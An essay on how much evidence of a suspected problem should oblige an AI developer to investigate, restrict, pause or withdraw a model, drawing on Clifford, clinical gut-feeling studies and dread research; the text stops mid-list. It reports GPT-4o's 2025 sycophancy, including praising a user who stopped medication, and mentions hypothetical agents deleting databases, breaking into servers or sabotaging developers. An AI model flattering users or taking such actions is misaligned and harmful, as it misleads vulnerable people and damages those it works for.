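# How much unease about an AI model should oblige its developer to act

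## What is a duty to act on a suspicion about a model?

AI developers often suspect that something is wrong with a model before they can say what it is, let alone prove it. A duty to act is an obligation to do something about such a suspected risk. It may be a moral obligation, or it may come from the law or a promise the company has made. People disagree mainly about the threshold, meaning how much evidence there must be before the duty begins, and about how much the developer must then do. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, in which a company fails to act against a real danger, but increases false alarms, in which it acts against a danger that doesn't exist.

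### Clifford's shipowner

Philosophers usually approach the problem through a story from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. A shipowner was about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. He knew that it was poorly built and had often needed repairs. Doubts about its seaworthiness troubled him, and he thought that perhaps he ought to pay for an overhaul. But he talked himself out of it, telling himself that the ship had survived many storms, that Providence would protect the families on board, and that suspecting the builders was ungenerous. He watched the ship leave with a light heart, and he collected the insurance when it sank.

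Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed that the ship was sound, but he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him", because he had become confident by stifling his doubts instead of looking into them. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound all along and made this voyage and many others safely. He says this would reduce the owner's guilt by "not one jot". Clifford argues that an action is right or wrong when someone does it, and that nothing that happens afterwards can change that. The owner had the same evidence and made the same choice in both versions, so if he is guilty in one, he is guilty in the other.

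Basu (2023), in *The Ethics of Belief*, a survey chapter with the same title as Clifford's essay, discusses the response that the owner was wrong to send the ship but that his belief was his own business. Clifford partly accepts this. He grants that a man still chooses what to do, however certain he feels, so his certainty does not excuse him from "the duty of investigating". But he adds that someone who already believes the ship is safe, or wants to believe it, will investigate badly. For AI developers, Clifford's concession matters more than the dispute about belief, because it means that even people who do not feel worried have a duty to investigate.

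The claim about the safe arrival is harder to accept, because people do blame by results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most of us blame that driver more. If we are right to, the owner whose ship arrives is less guilty than the owner whose ship sinks. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman replies to such cases that the unlucky person is responsible for more things, including a death, but is not more blameworthy. The two drivers were equally careless. That reply seems good enough here, because a developer has to decide about a model before anyone knows how things will turn out, and a threshold that depended on the outcome could not guide that decision. It still allows courts to treat the two drivers differently,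 as American tort law does.

Clifford wanted the owner to act on his doubts by having the ship inspected. He also objected to treating a suspicion as proof. His essay describes agitators who accuse their neighbours of stealing children without investigating the charge, and he condemns them even if it turns out to be true. Yet he allows that we must often "act upon probabilities" before the evidence justifies a belief, since acting is how we get better evidence. Together, these views support keeping the ship in port until she has been inspected. Clifford does not say what the owner should do if the surveyor is unsure.

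British law already had a procedure for real ships. Lifeboat magazine described the loss of several hundred lives a year and the campaign by Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, to stop it. Under the Merchant Shipping Act of 1876, as printed in the New Zealand Gazette, the Board of Trade could provisionally detain a ship it had "reason to believe" was unsafe, but only to have her surveyed. After the survey, it could release her or hold her until the owner made repairs. The Board could stop a ship briefly for inspection on weak evidence, but it needed stronger evidence to hold her for longer.

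The Act also made it a crime to send a ship to sea in such an unseaworthy state that it was likely to endanger life, unless the sender could prove that he had used all reasonable means to make it safe or that sending it was reasonable in the circumstances. The sender could be guilty even if nobody died, but only if the ship was unseaworthy. The owner in Clifford's second version, who ignored his doubts about a sound ship, would therefore have committed no offence, though Clifford still thinks he did wrong.

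### Where a developer can act, and what it can do

A model goes into use in stages. The developer trains it, tests it, uses it internally, perhaps releases it to a few customers, and perhaps then to everyone. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) separates these stages and adds two more: giving a model new tools or internet access, and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which nobody can recall once they are public. It advised starting with small or reversible deployments, so that a developer can notice harm while it can still do something about it.

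Outsiders tend to forget that developers use models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. It then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and planned no general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. A model used internally may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, so a developer that waits until release to ask whether a model is safe has already taken some of the risk.

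At any of these stages the developer can choose among roughly eight actions, which run from cheap to expensive:

1. Record the concern, so that other people can find it later.
2. Investigate it, for instance by running new tests or reading logs of what the model did.
3. Add safeguards, meaning measures that lower the chance or size of a harm, such as monitoring or stronger security.
4. Restrict access to fewer people, uses or features.
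5. Delay a step that has not begun, such as a release.
6. Pause, that is, temporarily stop training, testing, internal use or a release already under way.
7. Withdraw the model from people who have it.
8. Notify the authorities.

The order is approximate. Notifying a regulator takes far less work than withdrawing a product, but it comes last because it brings outsiders with legal powers into the decision. A law can require it alongside any of the other actions. Developers also combine actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, gave users more control, and restored limited access.

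A developer can take many steps short of shutting a model down. For models that customers reach through the developer's own servers, *Deployment Corrections* (2023) lists blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, cutting the model off from outside tools, and forbidding high-stakes uses. Withdrawing a model gets harder the longer a company waits. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. Once hospitals or energy companies depend on a model, removing it can itself do harm, which is a good reason to investigate early.

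### The ladder of evidence

The evidence a developer might have also comes in degrees.

| Rung | What the developer has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unease | A person's sense that something is wrong, without a stated harm or mechanism | A tester finds that a new version feels off and cannot say why |
| Unexplained observation | A behaviour that others can check but nobody can yet explain | A model keeps bringing up goblins |
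| Specific harm scenario | A described route from the model to a particular harm | An engineer sets out how a coding agent could delete a customer's database while tidying files |
| Capability that cannot be ruled out | Test results too weak or mixed to show that a dangerous ability is absent | A model fails a test of weapons-related biology, but experts suspect that better instructions would get it through |
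| Demonstrated capability | A test in which the model does the dangerous thing | A model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a web browser in a laboratory |
| Incident | Harm, or a near miss, in actual use | An agent breaks into another company's servers |

Some testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o had nothing more than unease to report before an over-flattering update went out in April 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) also describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. No failed test had pointed to the habit. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, a safety researcher asked the company to include the two words in an investigation of the chatbot's verbal tics. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to one of the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour.

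The goblin case also shows that the ladder measures only how much a developer knows about a problem, not how dangerous the problem is. OpenAI had excellent evidence of something nearly harmless. A developer could also have only a vague worry about something terrible, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic. Evidence can skip rungs too, since an incident can come without warning.

A trigger is the evidence or event that makes an action obligatory under a rule. The practical question is which rung should trigger which action, and there is no reason to expect the same rung to trigger all eight. Unease might be enough to oblige a developer to write down the concern and look into it, but nowhere near enough to oblige it to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

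Companies already write rules with several triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the AI company Magic. If its models pass certain benchmark scores, the engineers must tell the leadership and the board, and the company starts testing for dangerous abilities. Those tests trigger tighter security and limits on deployment. If the tests are not ready when a model passes the scores, Magic halts further development until they are. The reviewers wanted more, including an explicit threshold for pausing and a statement of what would count as enough mitigation.

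It also matters when a company chooses its triggers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order in risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies and analyses particular risks. Setting the criteria first helps because a developer with a finished model and waiting customers, like Clifford's shipowner, has an interest in believing that its product is safe. If it decides how much evidence is enough only after seeing the evidence, it will be tempted to ask for a little more than it has. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford had loaded his example by giving the owner this self-interest. That may be a fair complaint about a general theory of belief, but the example fits a developer because of that self-interest.

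Inspecting a model is much less reliable than surveying a hull. The UK government warned in 2023 that developers were unlikely to be able to define in advance a set of tests that would reliably detect every risk, and suggested that they also take into account "concerning and unexpected observations". A rule based only on test results would leave out the two lowest rungs of the ladder.

### Moral, voluntary and legal duties

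A moral duty to act does not have to be written down. *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (Pongiglione, 2021) gives the example of a driver parking a car, who should check that nobody is standing behind it before backing up. Gideon Rosen calls such requirements "procedural epistemic obligations", which are steps we must take to find out whether what we are doing is permissible. They follow from the ordinary duty not to hurt people. A driver who fails to check and hits someone is not excused by not knowing the person was there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers think that ignorance is no excuse when the ignorance is itself blameworthy.

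A voluntary commitment is a duty that a company takes on by making a promise. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, promising to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The words "as appropriate" leave much to the companies' judgement.

Legal duties come from statutes, regulations and court decisions, which can also make a company's own promises binding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks and then follow that plan. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so the company still largely picks its own threshold.

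Other legal duties start only when there is much more than a suspicion. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. The moral duty to check for a problem starts with much weaker evidence. A developer could therefore meet every reporting deadline and still fail to investigate its doubts, as Clifford's shipowner did when he let his ship sail without an inspection.

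### Three candidate thresholds

Three rules give different accounts of when a suspicion becomes strong enough to oblige a developer to act.

A dread threshold makes the duty depend on how frightening the possible harm is. Under this rule, a faint suspicion that a model could help cause a pandemic may oblige its developer to act, even though an equally faint suspicion that it gives bad tax advice does not.

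Under a specific-foreseeability threshold, a developer has a duty to act only when a reasonable developer would expect a particular kind of harm. A tester's sense that something is off does not oblige the developer to do anything further until someone can name a harm, such as the deletion of customers' files, and give a reason to expect it.

A precautionary threshold requires action against a serious possible harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. Under this rule, a developer that suspects its model could take down a power grid cannot use incomplete evidence as a reason to delay every measure.

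## Is a tester's unease evidence of danger?

These thresholds don't establish how strong a suspicion is as evidence. Unease, the weakest form of suspicion, is evidence of danger only if people feel it more often about models that turn out to be dangerous than about models that turn out to be fine. AI developers have published almost nothing on whether this is so. Medical researchers have measured the hunches of doctors and nurses, and their results are the best guide available.

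### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of ignored unease is one that OpenAI reported about itself. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and that each candidate went through several kinds of review. In offline evaluations, the model answered prepared sets of questions that tested its maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations checked mainly whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, and how it handled subjects such as suicide. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it. Experienced model designers also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in sessions informally called "vibe checks", to catch problems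 that the other tests might miss.

The April update combined several changes, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it.

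OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It decided to launch, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of what users had reported by then. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

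OpenAI said that launching was the wrong call and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. The programmer Simon Willison agreed, writing in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). OpenAI describes its choice as one between launching and withholding, but it could also have delayed for a few days, asked the testers what exactly felt off, and written a test for it.

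The company promised to formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on "qualitative signals" even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law examined whether OpenAI had kept the promise and could not tell, because OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The company's pause of its long-horizon model in 2026 is somewhat encouraging, since it acted after staff noticed failures that the existing tests had missed. But those staff had seen specific failures rather than just feeling uneasy, and the pause affected internal use, not a public launch. Outsiders will struggle to check this promise in any case. The public will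 probably never hear about a launch that OpenAI blocked because its testers were uneasy, or about testers' doubts that it overrode if the launch caused no trouble.

### Measuring a hunch

A sign is evidence of a danger if it appears more often when the danger is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often:

likelihood ratio = (share of dangerous cases in which the sign appears) ÷ (share of harmless cases in which it appears)

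A likelihood ratio of 1 means the sign is worthless as evidence. If a tester feels uneasy about every model, their unease has a ratio of 1, even though they will have felt uneasy before every disaster.

The same measure helps explain what went wrong with the A/B tests. People like flattery, and Georgetown Law cites research in which human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A sycophantic update should therefore do at least as well with users as a sound one, so a good A/B result was no evidence against sycophancy and may even have been slight evidence for it. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against a result that had no bearing on what was wrong. Nobody at the company had yet named the problem, but a developer can ask which faults any reassuring result would have revealed, and A/B tests are poor at revealing faults that users like.

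To calculate the ratio for a hunch, somebody has to record hunches before the outcome is known and then follow up every case, including the uneventful ones. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) did this in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, which covered 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium, with a recent illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded whether the child seemed seriously ill, based on the history and examination. The doctor also recorded any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if unsure why. A panel that did not know these answers later determined that 21 of the children had gone into hospital with a serious infection.

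The doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. These are the cases that resemble GPT-4o's, because the formal assessment was reassuring and the only sign of trouble was a hunch.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six children with serious infections, or 33%, and about 44 of the 3,363 others, or 1.3%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. That is very high for a feeling a doctor cannot explain, but it is also very imprecise because only six children had serious infections. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

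Even so, 44 of the 46 gut feelings were false alarms. A strong sign of a rare danger will usually be wrong, because harmless cases are so much more common. A gut feeling was still a good reason to examine a child more closely. Its absence was not much reassurance, though. Doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six children with serious infections, and the absence of one lowered the chance of a serious infection only from 0.2% to 0.1%.

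Van den Bruel and colleagues proposed that a gut feeling should make three things mandatory: a full and careful examination, advice from someone more experienced, and carefully worded advice to the parents in case the child got worse. They did not recommend sending every such child to hospital, and warned that if inexperienced doctors did so, they could fill emergency departments with healthy children. All three steps take fewer resources than a hospital admission. OpenAI's review process in April 2025 had no equivalent step between noting the testers' unease and deciding whether to launch.

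Other studies offer less support for gut feeling. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* that delay sick children's admission to hospital found only two studies of gut feeling. One was the Flemish study, and in the other, doctors had gut feelings more often about children who turned out to have serious bacterial infections, but the difference was not statistically significant. A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, covered 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, a gut feeling did not predict which children would come back to the doctor.

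The English result is a serious reason to doubt that unease is evidence of danger, but it can mislead in two ways. First, the clinicians prescribed more antibiotics to the children they felt uneasy about and referred more of them to hospital, which may have prevented some of the relapses that would have proved them right. Second, low energy, pallor and fast breathing all contributed to the gut feelings, so after adjusting for other factors, the researchers were measuring only what the feeling added to signs the clinicians had already recorded, which may have been very little. If the same is true of AI, a tester's unease is most useful where the developer has no good test for the problem, as with sycophancy in April 2025, and least useful where it already has one.

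Doctors can also use hunches and measurements together. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a checklist that largely rules out a serious infection if none of four signs is present: a clinician's gut feeling that something is wrong, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and, in children aged one to two and a half, diarrhoea. It flags 97% of the children with serious infections and correctly clears 87% of the rest. A gut feeling alone can stop the doctor from sending the child home reassured, just as a high temperature can.

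### Nurses' worry and Martha's Rule

Hospital nurses often say they knew a patient was getting worse before the monitors showed it. Many hospitals accept a nurse's worry as grounds for calling a doctor, although Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, point out that it is not always clear what nurses mean by the word. The review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found many reports of worry that came before any change in vital signs, but almost all of that research was retrospective. Researchers who start from patients who collapsed and ask whether a nurse had been worried will find many cases of worry, but they will miss the cases where a nurse worried and the patient did not get worse.

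Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by recording nurses' worry before anyone knew the outcome. Nurses on four wards of an American teaching hospital scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and updated the score when their worry changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours, and a score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4. A patient's chance of such a transfer was 0.15% on an ordinary day and 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4.

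The researchers also asked reviewers who didn't know the nurses' scores to examine 492 occasions when a nurse had thought a patient was deteriorating. The reviewers agreed with the nurse 77% of the time, even though about 97% of the strong worries had seemed mistaken. Many patients were getting worse and recovered on the ward, perhaps because a nurse had raised the alarm. How often a hunch is right therefore depends heavily on what counts as right, and anyone scoring AI testers' hunches will have to define that first.

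England's health service has since introduced Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 aged 13. It lets patients, relatives and staff ask a different team for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is listening. They can ask because they are worried, without naming a diagnosis. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. About a third of them, 4,336, concerned acutely deteriorating patients, and 2,504 of those calls led to a transfer or other change in treatment.

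Hospitals also calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls from June 2025 to March 2026, and in 81% of these cases the score would not have triggered a review. More than two thirds of those patients then needed a transfer or a change in treatment, so people were often right to worry about patients whose scores looked acceptable.

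Staff were right more often than families. About 60% of staff calls concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29% of relatives' calls and 20% of patients' own. Training may explain the gap, but staff, who made only 1,937 of the calls, may also have waited until they were surer before bypassing a colleague. NHS England's figures cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio because they leave out patients nobody called about. NHS England also advises caution in using them to compare different ways of raising the alarm.

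About two thirds of the calls were false alarms in the strict sense, although many of those raised other real problems, such as a delayed investigation or a medication mistake. The health service evidently finds this rate acceptable. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total passed 19,000 calls by July 2026, with a record 1,678 in that month alone, and that the rule will reach every emergency department in England by March 2028. A pilot in seven hospital trusts had found that emergency departments could handle the calls without extra clinical staff. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, so even the record month had only roughly one call for every 900 admissions. Each call obliges the hospital only to review the patient, so a false alarm takes little work.

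### When expert intuition deserves trust

A likelihood ratio from nurses on a hospital ward does not automatically apply to people who test AI models. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while his colleague in the field, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. Despite starting from opposing views, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The expert's environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback. They did not think an expert's own confidence was a reliable guide.

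Nurses meet both conditions. As Romero-Brufau and colleagues note, they watch patients closely and repeatedly, and they soon find out who got worse. In that study, nurses with more than a year's experience were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for newer nurses.

How much a tester's unease counts as evidence depends on what the tester is uneasy about. An OpenAI tester who had worked through several updates of GPT-4o had repeated experience with the same product, and hundreds of millions of users supplied feedback on its personality within days. That is fairly good training for noticing a change in tone, but poor training for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would sabotage its developer's work. Such harms are rare, and the warning signs may differ from one generation of models to the next. If the developer responds to a tester's unease by adding safeguards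 and nothing bad happens, the tester never learns whether the safeguards were needed. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals can have sound intuitions about one part of their job and poor ones about another, without being able to tell which is which. A tester who is very good at noticing flattery may well have poor intuitions about sabotage and not know it.

Some of the medical evidence, however, points to a less demanding standard. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite work on chest pain and on children's behavioural problems which suggests that gut feeling depends mostly on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the dangerous condition. In their own study, a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones was among the factors most closely linked to a doctor's gut feeling. Parents can notice such a difference because they know their child well, even though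 they are not experts in meningitis. A tester who has used a model every day for months could likewise notice that the new version is different without having seen the harm it might cause. That familiarity can justify a suspicion that something has changed, but not a judgment about how dangerous the change is.

The senior Flemish doctors had fewer gut feelings than their junior colleagues, but theirs were no more accurate. The researchers suspected that senior doctors had gradually learned to assess the cues consciously. Tests can similarly replace hunches at an AI developer. Once OpenAI has a working test for sycophancy, its testers no longer need a hunch to catch it, and their unease is more useful for problems the company cannot yet measure.

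### Staff impressions where the tests run out

Developers have begun to rely on impressions for some of their most important judgements, because models keep getting top marks on the formal tests. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Those tests could no longer show that the model fell short of the relevant capability threshold. According to the system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's testing, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools.

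The practice has continued. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included an internal survey alongside task-based test results. Outside evaluators also draw on staff impressions. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests advanced models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR also concluded that the model was substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this conclusion mainly on one programming challenge, a questionnaire Anthropic filled in, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

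A survey is better evidence than a stray remark that a model feels off, because everyone answers the same specific question, including the people who are not worried. Anthropic's staff are also well placed to answer, since they use the models constantly and know what a junior researcher does all day. But Anthropic used its survey to conclude that an ability was absent, and the Flemish doctors' hunches were weakest at ruling things out. The sample is also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from the staff, a unanimous no would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. The employees also have a stake in the answer, because a yes could oblige their employer to add expensive safeguards. In the survey's favour, the employees gave a dated forecast, so Anthropic could check after three months who was right. That would give its staff the kind of feedback that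 Kahneman and Klein had in mind.

Impressions can also differ from measurements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an exercise from the newest system card in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific projects. Thirteen of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of the 16 working on rare earths said they could not possibly have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model may save people a great deal of time on a plan that would not work. A developer that had only asked the participants for their impressions would therefore have been more alarmed than one that had also graded their work.

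Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's decisions about whether a new model has crossed a threshold are, at the margin, "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then somebody makes a judgement. He says the judgement is usually good, and for Mythos 5.2 he agrees with Anthropic about biological weapons. He disagrees about automated AI research, where METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up the work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. When two informed people get different impressions from the same evidence, no test is left to settle the matter, and the one who works for the developer decides.

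### The hunches that came to nothing

The main objection is that people remember the hunches that came true. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires all four cells of the doctors' table. The public record on AI testers supplies one case for the top left, GPT-4o, where the testers were uneasy and the model was bad. Nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times before, and perhaps somebody thought each of those versions felt slightly off too. Companies write long explanations of launches that go wrong, but have no reason to write one when a tester worried and nothing happened. A vague doubt also looks much sharper once everyone knows what it was about.

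Vague doubts are also easy to vindicate. The GPT-4o testers were concerned about tone and style, and the problem turned out to be sycophancy. That seems close enough to give them credit, since flattery shows in tone, but "slightly off" would have fitted just as well if the model had turned out to be rude or lazy. The Flemish researchers could not interpret their doctors' doubts so generously, because they counted a case only if the infection was on a fixed list and the patient spent at least 24 hours in hospital.

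The objection holds against anyone who puts a number on testers' unease, including anyone who borrows the doctors' likelihood ratio of 25.5. But not knowing the ratio for testers doesn't mean it is 1, which would make their unease uninformative. Testers get practice and feedback on problems of tone and personality, so it would be surprising if their unease about those problems carried no information. How much the missing data matters depends on what the unease is supposed to justify. If it only obliges the developer to question the tester and run some new tests, a false alarm wastes a few days of work, so a fairly weak sign is enough. But anyone who proposes to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people because a tester has a bad feeling needs to know how often such feelings are wrong, which is not possible at present.

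Developers could find out by asking every tester to score their unease from 0 to 4 before each launch, as the nurses did, and to note what it was about, then comparing the scores with what happened. Launches alone would provide too few cases. Van den Bruel and colleagues needed 3,369 apparently healthy children to find six who were ill, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But testers also see many candidate versions that never reach the public, each with dozens of behaviours that developers could check later, and several companies could pool their records. Within a year or two, developers might learn from these records whether testers are good at noticing flattery or evasiveness. They would learn little about whether testers can recognise a model that would help to start a pandemic, because there would hopefully be no such cases to compare with their scores.

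## Should dread decide when a developer acts?

The harms that frighten people most are often those testers have least practice recognising. A dread threshold would require a developer to act when that fear is strong enough. People often reason this way about AI, and the philosopher Hans Jonas made a serious argument that seems to support them. But the rule can work only if fear carries the information a developer needs.

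### How psychologists measure dread

Risk researchers use "dread" for a group of features of hazards that tend to go together. People dread a hazard when they feel unable to control it, it could kill many people at once, an accident would probably be fatal, and the thought of it produces a gut reaction. Unlike a tester's unease, dread requires an imagined harm but doesn't require contact with the hazard. People can dread a nuclear accident without going near a reactor.

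The standard way of measuring dread, called the psychometric paradigm, goes back to *How safe is safe enough?*, in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) questioned 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, skiing, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study and described its procedure in *What makes risk acceptable?* Some participants scored the benefits of each item. Others scored the risk of dying from it, giving the least risky item a 10, an item twice as risky a 20, and so on. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable. Finally, they rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as how new the risk is, whether people take it voluntarily, how well scientists understand it, and whether people can think about it calmly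 or dread it.

Averaging the answers gives a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale. Many of the columns rise and fall together. For example, participants typically thought that voluntary risks were also well known and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the table. With two scores, and with all the ratings put on a common scale, a hazard's rating on any one scale is roughly:

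rating ≈ (a × dread score) + (b × unknown score)

Each hazard has its own two scores, and each scale has its own weights, a and b. The scales for gut-level dread, catastrophe and fatality had large weights on the first score, and those for newness, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding on the second. The calculation produces the scores, but the researchers named them "dread" and "unknown" after seeing which scales had large weights on each.

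A follow-up study, *Rating the Risks*, found the same two factors among students, members of a local club and professional risk experts. The researchers could predict the students' and club members' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the participants' own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine scales.

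In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic reported results for a larger set of 81 hazards. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. When Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed Americans in 2013, the ranking of the 30 original items had barely changed, and dread had more influence than in 1978. Participants rated nuclear power as riskier than anything except handguns, and well above cars, which kill far more people. These studies describe what people want, so someone who proposes a dread threshold still has to show that developers ought to follow it.

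### How frightening people find AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) applied the same scales to AI in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asking 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and unknown. Yet the workers rated it, along with internet browsing, as the least risky of the seven, far below malware or stolen passwords. For each hazard, people who felt more dread also tended to see more risk, but a developer who ranked the hazards by dread would have misjudged which ones worried these workers most. The workers were rating tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E, and might have answered differently about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

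Fear of AI is linked to support for regulation, but it doesn't always make people want restraint. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who thought current rules were not strict enough had a 59.8% probability of being strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for those who thought the rules appropriate. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This may be because people who expect other countries to build military AI want their own to have it too. A developer that dreads a rival's model could likewise conclude that it should work faster.

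A developer that sets a dread threshold must also specify whose dread counts. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to extend that fear to other kinds. The German broadcaster DW describes research in which about one in three Americans saw the end of the world as personal and imminent. Those who expected it in their lifetime feared AI more and were more willing to make sacrifices to counter it. *Between AI fear and digital agency* suggests that inexperienced users may overestimate the threats from generative AI, while skilled users may underestimate them because they are overconfident. The same model could therefore cross the threshold or stay below it depending on whom the developer asks.

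### Jonas's argument from fear

Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He was writing mainly about technology's effects on nature and future generations, but his "heuristics of fear" provides the best available case for a dread threshold. As applied to a developer, it has five steps:

1. Fear shows us what we value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," as Jonas puts it in a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes.
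2. The worst outcomes of modern technology cannot be undone.
3. Nobody can predict the effects of technology well enough to rule those outcomes out.
4. Nobody may gamble with what Jonas, in a line quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, calls "the existence or essence of man as a whole".
5. So when forecasts about such an outcome disagree, the bad forecast deserves more weight than the good one.

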